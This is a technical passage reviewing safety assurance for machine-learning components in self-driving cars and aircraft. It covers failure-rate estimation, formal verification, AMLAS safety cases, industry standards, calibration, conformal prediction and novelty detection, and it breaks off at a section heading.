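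The tests varied the angle of descent (from 1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles). For normal operation, P made angles near 3 degrees most likely and gave more weight to short distances. Moss and colleagues then fitted a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts where the network will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, they used the surrogate to choose three new tests: one in a region where its predictions were uncertain, one near the edge of a known failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. They used the results to improve the surrogate before the next round.

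After 333 rounds, the network had failed in 571 of 999 tests, or 57.2 percent. Random tests drawn from P would have produced about 6 failures, or 0.6 percent. To estimate the overall failure probability, Moss and colleagues used the finished surrogate to predict success or failure at 250,000 combinations of angle and distance, and weighted each prediction by the probability of that combination under P. The estimate was 0.0058, about one missed runway in 170 images. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1 percent of the true value after 999 tests.

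Choosing the tests considerably reduces the number needed, even though these failures are not very rare. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a failure rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 observed failures, or about 16,500 random tests here. With chosen tests, the estimate seemed to settle after just over 400. However, the surrogate predicted nearly all of the 250,000 outcomes, so the total could leave out a small failure region that contained none of the 999 tests.

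The estimate also depends on P. If pilots flew steep approaches more often than P assumes, the true failure rate could be different, and more simulated tests would not reveal the error. Moss and colleagues emphasise this dependence and recommend learning P from recorded flights. In the driving example, if dangerous cut-ins happened on 1 in 1,000 trips instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate would be ten times the estimate. An event that P leaves out has probability zero and adds nothing to the estimate, however badly the system handles it.

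An inaccurate simulator causes a different error, because it makes f itself wrong. Real camera images may show glare or dirt on the lens that the simulated images lack. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the safe test points in a real aircraft and comparing the results. This would catch simulator errors in ordinary conditions, but not in those too dangerous to fly. Their study also left out roll angle, weather, time of day and differences between airports, so 0.0058 is the failure rate for a simplified world. Engineers can still use the results to learn which failures are likely and fix those first.

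### Proving properties of neural networks

Sampling always leaves some inputs untested. *Formal verification* avoids this by proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated region. Usually, the proof shows that the network's answer stays the same for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

Most methods calculate with ranges. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier calculates such ranges for every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still higher than the highest possible score for any other answer, the verifier has proved the property for the whole region.

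The ranges tend to widen more than necessary from layer to layer, so the result is often inconclusive. The verifier then divides the problem into cases and checks each one separately. The number of cases can double with each division, which is why large networks take so much computation to verify.

An annual competition tracks how far these methods scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed in July 2026 on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, because verifiers can have bugs too. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at US universities,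 came first. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

Verification is most useful for small control networks. One set of problems uses 45 networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another set requires proof that a controller keeps a system safe from every starting state within set bounds, not just near tested examples. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and include a model of how the system moves, so the proof depends on that model's accuracy.

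Image classifiers are much harder to verify. Kaulen trained some of the most provably robust classifiers available and ran α,β-CROWN on them for up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that the RobustBench leaderboard also uses, one network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, the tool proved that changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale would not alter the network's answer. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best proven figure was 35.5 percent. The leading model on RobustBench keeps 73.7 percent accuracy against changes of that size, but only under the attacks used in the test, whereas the 35.5 percent holds against every possible attack of that size.

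The National Academies committee judged in its 2025 report that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" leading perception models, and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models. The problems in the 2026 competition give little reason to revise that judgement. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it appears in just 18 problems, some of which let only a few pixels vary. The vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the benchmark's organisers shrank them to make verification feasible.

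Another obstacle, besides size, is that nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a mathematical condition on pixels. Proofs therefore usually concern small disturbances to an image whose correct answer is already known. One benchmark verifies that a robot's classifier gives the same answer when its camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

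Another benchmark covers more meaningful changes by connecting the network that steers a taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates camera images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check the steering for whole ranges of positions instead of single images. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce, but it can't guarantee that real taxiways look like the generated ones.

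Even with these limits, proofs have an advantage after an update, because a developer can rerun them on the new version using only computer time but has to accumulate failure-free miles again from zero.

### Assumptions about novel inputs

Testers face a special problem with a *novelty detector*, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. They need novel examples, but engineers who collect such examples usually want to train the system on them, after which the examples are no longer novel.

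The National Academies committee describes a partial solution. Engineers collect a set of unfamiliar objects, keep some of them out of training and measure how many of those the detector catches. They repeat the test as they add more of the other objects to the training data, plot the error rate each time and extend the curve to estimate how well the detector will work after deployment. The estimate is valid only if the collected objects are representative of the unfamiliar objects that appear after deployment, which nobody can check beforehand.

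Testing whether a system notices that it has left its ODD is easier, because several teams can independently collect examples that fall outside the stated conditions. If one team overlooks a kind of departure, another may include it. The result still depends on how well their examples cover the ways the system will actually leave its ODD.

Developers can at least test the assumption about novelties on past data. For example, they can train a detector only on data from before 2025 and count how many of the new kinds of vehicle that appeared in 2025 and 2026 it flags. A good score would show that the detector could have handled those two years. It would also be some evidence that the detector will handle the next two, but developers can confirm this only by monitoring the system in use.

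## Proposed changes to the engineering process

Several groups also want to change the steps before testing, so that engineers decide what a learned component must handle, and gather data to match, before they train it. They usually start from the *V-model*, a standard plan for building safety-critical systems. The left arm of the V runs down from requirements to design, the bottom is implementation, and the right arm runs up through verification and validation. Each check on the right corresponds to a decision on the left.

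### The V-model with learned components

The National Academies committee proposes changes to all three phases. In the requirements phase, engineers would first write a *scenario catalogue*, which divides the ODD into situations such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. An entry can specify the weather, other road users and any attacks the system must withstand.

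Engineers would then specify how many training examples each learned component needs in each scenario, and the *dimensions of variation* along which the examples must differ. For a vehicle detector, these might include the vehicles' height, width, colour and speed. To estimate the number of examples, engineers collect a small sample, train on growing portions of it and plot the accuracy. This *learning curve* often follows a regular pattern, so they can extend it to see how much data a given accuracy would take. The accuracy target is a compromise between the cost of data, the component's error rate and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the system.

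In the implementation phase, engineers collect the data and train the components. Because ordinary training favours common cases, the committee wants each scenario to have its own error target and training to use *cost-sensitive learning*, which counts mistakes in severe scenarios more heavily. If a component misses its target and the learning curve is still rising, more data will help. If the curve is flat, the remaining errors probably come from noisy sensors, inconsistent labels or objects the camera cannot see, and engineers need to fix those causes instead.

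Separate targets also protect against changes in the mix of cases. Suppose that scenario 1 makes up a share w₁ of use and has an error rate e₁, and so on for k scenarios. Then

overall error = w₁e₁ + … + wₖeₖ

The overall error is an average of the scenarios' error rates, weighted by how often each scenario occurs, so it can't exceed the highest of those rates. If every scenario meets a 1 percent target, the overall error stays at or below 1 percent however the mix of scenarios changes. This holds only if the catalogue covers every situation and the cases within each scenario stay the same.

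In the verification phase, a separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own data and measures the error in each scenario. The team is separate because one that forgot rainy nights when collecting the training data would probably forget them in testing too. The committee also suggests that several teams draw up requirements independently, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound.

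The verifiers also look for shortcuts. In a *mutation test*, they change something that should not matter, such as the background of an image, and check whether the answer stays the same. Tools can also show which parts of an image led to a decision, but the National Academies committee considers them too labour-intensive at present.

### A car cuts in front of a truck

Dietterich considers a car cutting in from the left in front of a self-driving truck on a freeway. The truck could hit the car, collide with a vehicle beside or behind it, or leave the road. To reduce these risks before a car cuts in, the truck keeps a minimum following distance, slows down when another vehicle overtakes it, and slows down or changes lanes when someone tailgates it. These safeguards lead to requirements for perception, braking, steering, brake lights and the controller's response time.

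Some illustrative numbers show how a limit on deaths can become a requirement for data. Dietterich's limit for the truck is one death in 100 million hours. Suppose that the designers allow cut-ins a tenth of this risk, or one death in a billion hours, and that a car cuts in dangerously close once every 100 hours. Suppose also that one late detection in 1,000 leads to a death. Then

allowed rate of late detections = 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻² × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁴

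The perception component may therefore detect the car late in at most 1 of 10,000 cut-ins.

Suppose that a component trained on 10,000 examples detects 1 percent of cut-ins late, and that its learning curve shows that quadrupling the data halves this rate. Reaching the target of 1 in 10,000 means reducing the rate by a factor of 100, which takes 10,000 times as much data, or 100 million examples. If the designers instead lengthen the following distance until only one late detection in 10,000 leads to a death, the target relaxes to 1 in 1,000 and the component needs 1 million examples.

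The implementation team collects cut-ins with different gaps, speeds, vehicle types, light and weather. In training, it gives more weight to a car that enters the lane 10 metres ahead than to one that enters 80 metres ahead. If the learning curve flattens too early because spray hides small cars, the team might add radar.

The verification team then collects cut-ins on other roads. By the 3/n rule, it needs 3,000 cut-ins without a late detection to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. Collecting that many would take 300,000 hours of ordinary driving, so the team stages most of them on a test track or simulates them. It also edits the flashing indicators out of some recordings, because if most cars in the training data signalled first, the component may have learned to rely on the signal and would react late to a driver who doesn't give one.

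### Finding the examples that a model lacks

No dataset contains every possible input, so safety depends on sensible behaviour between the training examples. Dietterich proposes checking this directly. Take two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and a number α between 0 and 1:

departure = | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

The first term is the component's answer at a point between the two examples. The term in square brackets is the answer at that point on a straight line between the two known answers. Engineers search for the point where these two answers differ most, collect an example there, find the right answer and retrain the component. They repeat this until the search finds no more regions where the component behaves badly.

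Suppose the truck's learned controller brakes at 4 m/s² when a car cuts in 20 metres ahead and at 2 m/s² when a car cuts in 40 metres ahead. Linear interpolation gives 3 m/s² at 30 metres. If the controller brakes at only 0.5 m/s² there, it differs from the interpolated value by 2.5 m/s², so engineers would collect data on cut-ins at about 30 metres.

The method must combine meaningful quantities such as distance and speed, because blending the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure rather than a scene halfway between them. A large departure from the straight line isn't always an error, since the right response may change abruptly, for instance from braking to changing lanes. The straight line may also be wrong, so a small departure doesn't prove that the component is right. The search covers only the region between known cases. Dietterich illustrates the proposal with a function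 of one input and warns that the available methods for finding the largest departure may not scale.

Engineers can also search for hazardous scenes with AdvSim, the tool that alters recorded traffic. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a vehicle near the self-driving car in a recorded scene.
2. Change its acceleration and steering within physical limits.
3. Simulate what the car's lidar would then have detected.
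4. Run the whole driving system and score its planned path, with a higher score for collisions and for departing from the path that a human driver took.
5. Repeat, and keep the change with the highest score.

The altered vehicle is not allowed to cross the human driver's recorded path, so a safe response always exists, and developers can use the human path as the correct answer in retraining.

Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems on scenes they chose for close interactions between vehicles. Changing one vehicle's behaviour raised the average share of scenes with a collision within five seconds from 13.9 to 32.8 percent. For P3, which they later retrained, the share rose from 8.5 to 32.0 percent. This is an increase of 276 percent. Dietterich's slides give the increase as 376 percent, which is the new share as a percentage of the old one.

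After P3 trained on altered scenes as well, it collided in 17.7 percent of altered scenes and 7.3 percent of the original ones. The extra training did not make it worse at the original scenes. However, about three quarters of the improvement on altered scenes did not require altering any traffic. When Wang and colleagues instead gave P3 further training on only the hardest recorded scenes, its collision rate on altered scenes fell to 21.1 percent.

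The tests were simpler than real driving, because the system made one five-second plan that it could not revise and the other vehicles did not react to it. *Adv3D* (2023) instead runs the complete system in a simulation that responds to its actions. Developers would also have to repeat the search for each new system. P3 collided in 32.0 percent of the scenes designed to defeat it, but in only 6.8 to 14.0 percent of those designed to defeat the other three systems.

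### AMLAS and the safety case

The V-model organises the work, but a regulator also needs an argument that the resulting component is safe. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build that argument during development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS using the example of a component that finds stop signs in camera images.

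| Stage | Evidence | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the component, the system and its environment, and the component's safety requirements | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets, and results of expert review or simulation | A detection score of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | Separate sets for development, internal tests and verification, with a log of their origin | Remove German signs that do not exist on UK roads |
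| 4. Training | A log of design choices, and internal test results | Reasons for starting from a model built for a truck |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and any formal proofs | The density of fog at which the score falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, and results of tests in the complete system | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

The safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers divide this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For example, they divide the claim that the data are sufficient into claims that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and link each of these to a validation result. AMLAS provides templates for the tree, which engineers fill in with the details of their component. Assumptions appear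 beside the claims that depend on them, so a reviewer can see where to object.

The step from safety requirements to measurable targets is likely to draw objections. The component has separate limits for missed signs, false alarms and errors in position, but the detection score combines all three. A component could score 0.90 and still miss too many signs, so the engineers must show that any component with that score also meets every limit. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among the method's open questions.

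### Standards in cars and aviation

Carmakers can follow several standards, though these are not laws in themselves. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short, such as when low sun blinds a camera. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, gives the fullest guidance on machine learning.

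ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the V-model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers should derive a component's safety requirements from its function, its range of inputs, safety analyses and any weaknesses that appear in use. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for continuous monitoring and improvement throughout the vehicle's life, according to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025). UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with evidence and reasoning for each claim.

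Aviation has no finished standard for learned components. Its existing rules require developers to trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each one, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Nobody can trace the millions of parameters in a neural network to requirements.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

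According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude functions above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and therefore any function whose failure could destroy an aircraft. It would probably not cover a runway detector that a pilotless aircraft needed for landing.

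EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed its own specifications in November 2025, but they are not final. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests, checks that the data are representative and a plan for monitoring after deployment.

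### An open world has no complete catalogue

A scenario catalogue can't list kinds of objects and events that don't exist yet, and people overlook some that do. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, discuss a "semantic gap" between what designers intend and what they specify, which widens as the environment becomes more complex. They report continuing debate over whether a convincing safety argument is possible for a function as complex as detecting obstacles with a camera. Burton and others had earlier made a convincing argument for a much simpler learned function.

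Teams that list scenarios independently can estimate how many they have all missed. Suppose one team lists 200 scenarios, another lists 150, and 120 appear on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are 150/0.6 = 250 in total. The two lists together contain 230, so about 20 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because teams with similar experience tend to overlook the same things.

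Another option is to derive the operating conditions from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) describes a method that gives any new condition a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for conditions closer to recorded ones. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score passes a threshold. The paper tests the method on artificial data and on an aviation case. The method can capture combinations that experts would struggle to write down, such as how the safe landing speed varies with wind and visibility. However, people still choose which quantities to record, so the ODD can't reflect a hazard that those quantities don't capture.

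Defenders accept that the catalogue will stay incomplete. The National Academies committee would use the update loop to handle what the catalogue missed. Dietterich argues that design is never finished, and that developers should keep the whole design process on standby so they can resume it when a new hazard appears. This answer is reasonable when early encounters with a new hazard cause little harm, but it helps less if the first encounter is fatal.

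### Data targets can be very expensive

The stop-sign example shows how quickly the demand for data grows as conditions are added. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. They ask for examples of every viable combination, and there could be up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. At 100 images per combination, a single type of sign could need 172,800 images.

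Developers can reduce the cost by relaxing a component's target and adding protection elsewhere, as in the truck example. They can also create rare examples artificially, as Paterson and colleagues suggest for heavy rain, though this has the same drawback as other simulated data. The AdvSim results suggest that developers should first make better use of the hard cases they have already recorded. The committee acknowledges that engineers still need better tools for specifying and collecting data.

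### End-to-end models have no parts to specify

The committee's plan suits a car whose software has separate components. The committee's example of a typical architecture has eight for vision alone. Many newer driving models are *end-to-end*, meaning one network turns sensor data into a planned path. If no component reports detections, engineers can't set a limit on how often cut-ins are detected late.

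Engineers can still write a scenario catalogue for an end-to-end model, set a limit on collisions in each scenario and specify the training data for the whole network. AdvSim can test such a model because it needs only the system's inputs and planned path. One of the four systems in the AdvSim tests turns lidar and map data directly into a path, and its collision rate rose from 20.4 to 25.2 percent on altered scenes. Engineers can no longer compensate for a weak component with a strong safeguard, unless they add a separate one, such as emergency braking with its own radar. Some end-to-end models, including P3, also output a prediction of which areas other vehicles will occupy, which engineers can test separately.

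Language models inside vehicles pose a harder problem because another company usually trains them, so the carmaker can't specify the training data or inspect every choice the supplier made. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, has only a few short sections on whether a model's goals match what people want.

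### Use so far

Engineers have applied these methods to real systems, though mostly in case studies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned component that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. This is a fairly easy case because the component does not have to interpret street scenes. Other teams have used AMLAS for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Defining an unsafe treatment was one of the hardest parts of the sepsis project, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do it together.

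The strongest example is a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, which is in clinical use and undergoing trials. After deployment, its developers found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. Their original analysis had missed this hazard, so they returned to the first stage of AMLAS and reassessed the hazards. The problem could have gone unnoticed in standard accuracy figures because the diagnosis was correct. Nobody has yet measured whether systems built with AMLAS cause less harm than others, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method in further case studies.

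## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back safely

Designers can't foresee every kind of object, so a deployed system has to notice unfamiliar inputs and respond in a way that causes little harm.

### One input through a running system

Suppose a driverless car is travelling down a mapped street at noon in dry weather. A person rides towards it on an electric unicycle, a vehicle missing from the car's training data. The car's software processes the camera image in six steps.

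1. **Prediction.** A learned component finds an object and names the most likely class, here "pedestrian".
2. **Confidence.** The component gives each class a probability, such as 80 percent for a pedestrian, 17 percent for a cyclist and 3 percent for a bollard.
3. **Novelty check.** A novelty detector compares the object with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.
4. **ODD check.** Another component checks the street, the light and the weather against the ODD. All are within limits.
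5. **Decision.** The planner chooses a path and a speed, using the results of the earlier steps.
6. **Fallback.** If the planner finds no acceptably safe way to continue, the car switches to a simpler controller, stops or calls a human.

The component must choose one of its known classes, so it misclassifies the unicycle rider, and the ODD check detects no problem. Only the novelty check is meant to catch the unicycle. The National Academies committee wants every learned component to have its own novelty detector.

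### Calibration

A planner can use a confidence of 80 percent only if the component is right in about 80 percent of such cases. This agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency is called *calibration*. Neural networks are often overconfident, and engineers commonly correct this with *temperature scaling*. They divide the network's raw score for each class by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

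probability of class k = exp(scoreₖ / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all classes

If the raw scores are 4 for a pedestrian and 1 for a cyclist, the probability of a pedestrian is 95 percent with T = 1 and 82 percent with T = 2. Engineers choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-back examples. A small set is enough to tune a single number, but the examples must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so the component makes as many mistakes as before.

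Calibration is averaged over many inputs, so it can hide errors in particular conditions. Suppose a component reports 90 percent confidence in all its answers and is right 94 percent of the time by day and 54 percent at night. If a tenth of its inputs come at night, it is right 90 percent of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. The National Academies committee therefore wants engineers to check calibration separately in each scenario.

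Engineers can also recalibrate a system while it runs if the correct answers become available. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can record the actual path within a few seconds, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Its most common form has four steps.

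1. Engineers hold back n labelled examples that the component did not train on.
2. For each example, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the component gave to the right answer. A high score means that the component did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff q.
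4. For a new input, the system outputs every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 1 percent, q is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.9, the set contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 10 percent. For the unicycle rider, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, so the planner can allow for both a cyclist's speed and a pedestrian's sudden turns.

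If the new example comes from the same source as the 999 held-back ones, the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it doesn't exceed the cutoff. This holds whatever the component, though a poor one produces larger sets.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the held-back examples and the new one is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the sets contain the right answer 99.2 percent of the time by day and 80 percent at night, and night scenes make up 1 percent of the held-back examples. Overall coverage is then 99 percent, which meets the guarantee. If the company later extends its service until half the driving happens at night, coverage falls to 89.6 percent. For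 a new kind of object, coverage is zero, because the right answer is not among the classes the system can output.

Adaptive versions adjust the miss rate as outcomes arrive. After each prediction, the system updates α:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1 percent and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.00495, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises α by 0.00005, so 99 successes cancel one miss. Over a long run, the system therefore misses about once in 100 predictions, whatever the inputs are. After 100,000 predictions, the observed miss rate will be within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, as long as the set can grow to include every possible answer.

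This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average. The misses may all fall in the first minutes of a snowstorm, before the prediction sets have grown. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, so it suits forecasts of movement better than medical diagnoses.

### Distance and density

A distance-based novelty detector scores an input x by how far it lies from the nearest training example:

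novelty(x) = smallest distance between x and any training example

A density-based detector fits a probability distribution P to the training examples and gives improbable inputs a high score:

novelty(x) = −log P(x)

The two approaches are closely related. If P is a bell curve, −log P(x) is half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, plus a constant. With either score, engineers choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

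Both work well on simple measurements. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of a detector that knows two species of iris, whose petals average about 4.9 centimetres in length with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A flower of a third species, with petals of 1.5 centimetres, is more than four standard deviations from that average, so it is easy to detect.

Distances between raw images are nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar situations, because a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels. Detectors instead compare *features*, the numbers a neural network computes from an image on the way to its answer. But a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Suppose a network learned to tell pedestrians from cars by height and width alone. A unicycle rider is about as tall and as wide as a pedestrian, so the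 distance between their features is close to zero, and no threshold on that distance can flag the rider without also flagging ordinary pedestrians.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and showed it images from all ten. Training had pulled the six known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters. Most images from the four novel classes stayed near the centre, between the clusters, and others landed among the known images. Dietterich concludes that the learned features can't be used to detect novel images inside the clusters.

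AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, a detector based on the distance to the nearest class average scored 0.597, while a simpler detector, which raises an alarm when the network's highest class score is low, scored 0.883.

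Dietterich and Guyer explain the difference by what the features respond to. Known images strongly activated about ten features on average, and novel ones only about six. The simpler detector therefore works by noticing that familiar features are missing. This leads to two kinds of error:

- **False alarms on hidden objects.** A known object that is partly hidden also lacks familiar features. In a test on another set of photographs, blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
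- **Missed novelty beside a familiar object.** If an image contains both, the familiar object activates the usual features. A person on an electric unicycle is a difficult case of this kind, because the person is familiar and only the vehicle is new.

In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with ten known classes, making the training data more varied by adding 80 further classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

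### What larger pretrained models have changed

Developers now often use features from large models pretrained on broad collections of images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several such models without further training. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, detected unfamiliar images much better than CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. CLIP failed on some tasks that required fine distinctions.

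The size of the pretrained model matters as well. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used features from three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The detector simply measured the distance from the average of the familiar images, much like the one that did so badly in 2022. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the similar CIFAR-100 as the novel data, AUROC rose from 0.864 with the small model to 0.970 with the large one. On two harder test sets, it rose from 0.714 to 0.865 and from 0.700 to 0.908.

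Barkley and colleagues also tried a more complex detector. On the harder test sets, its average score differed from that of the plain distance by 0.093 with the small model and by only 0.005 with the large one. The quality of the features now matters more than the choice of detector. Language models showed a similar trend. On requests to a virtual assistant, AUROC for spotting unknown kinds of request rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

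These scores aren't conclusive, because novel objects can resemble familiar ones more closely than those in most tests do. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They examined 2,597 images that an earlier check could not assign to any of the dataset's 1,000 classes, and confirmed that 655 showed something outside those classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, with the label "electric ray".

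With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar images, every combination of model and detector missed at least 51 percent of the novel ones. The largest DINOv3 model, with 6.7 billion parameters, missed 64 percent with its best detector. On eleven older test sets, the best detector for another strong model missed between 1 and 48 percent. The new test exaggerates the problem for ordinary use because it consists of images that people had already mislabelled, but a system most needs a warning when images are confusing.

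The best results came from models that compare images with text. Such a detector has a list of names for the known classes and another for other things, and it raises an alarm when an image matches the other names better. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model write 20 close relatives of each known class, about 19,600 names in total. The best miss rate with these names was 51 percent. When they gave the same detector the correct names of the novel objects, the miss rate was only 6 percent, so the features were good enough to separate the images and the list of names was the weak point. However, the list can't include the names of objects that don't exist yet, such as future vehicles.

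### When detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

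*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without restrictions on the data, a system can't in general learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, because familiar and novel data may overlap. Even when they don't overlap, learning to tell them apart can be impossible. In that case, a standard type of neural network can learn to do it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The results are better for novel images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

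Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. A gap between two familiar examples may contain more familiar inputs or a new kind of object, and the examples are consistent with both.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a less demanding definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the particular data. Several cases that were not learnable under the stricter definition then become learnable. For example, detection is learnable if novel inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. The algorithm is a distance-based detector that accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts a novel input, because none lies that close, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the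 familiar region.

The result explains why such detectors often work in practice and why they fail. They work if there is a gap and engineers know its width. Engineers can't determine the width from familiar examples alone, and the images collected by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that current feature spaces sometimes have no gap.

### Checking the ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) check tests for conditions that the designers have listed, whereas a novelty detector looks for anything unusual. Satellite positioning, for example, can show whether a car is on a permitted street. The National Academies committee suggests that engineers "surround" the ODD with examples of ways to leave it, train a classifier on them, and set its threshold to catch nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

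A simple formula may be enough when the conditions are measurable quantities. In the data-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues, the score of a new condition combines its closeness to each recorded one, measured from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − (1 − closeness₁) × (1 − closeness₂) × … × (1 − closenessₙ)

If a new condition has a closeness of 0.6 to one recorded landing, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conformal prediction sets the threshold based on a chosen share of acceptable conditions that the check may wrongly exclude. Every condition that engineers have recorded as outside the operational design domain (ODD) must score below the threshold. The check uses a fixed formula instead of a neural network because a learned detector would need safety evidence and an ODD of its own.

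Departures from the operational design domain (ODD) are often easier to confirm than novel objects. Fog lasts for minutes, so a car can combine many readings and compare them with a weather report, whereas an unfamiliar vehicle may be in view for only a few seconds.

### Rare novelties and false alarms

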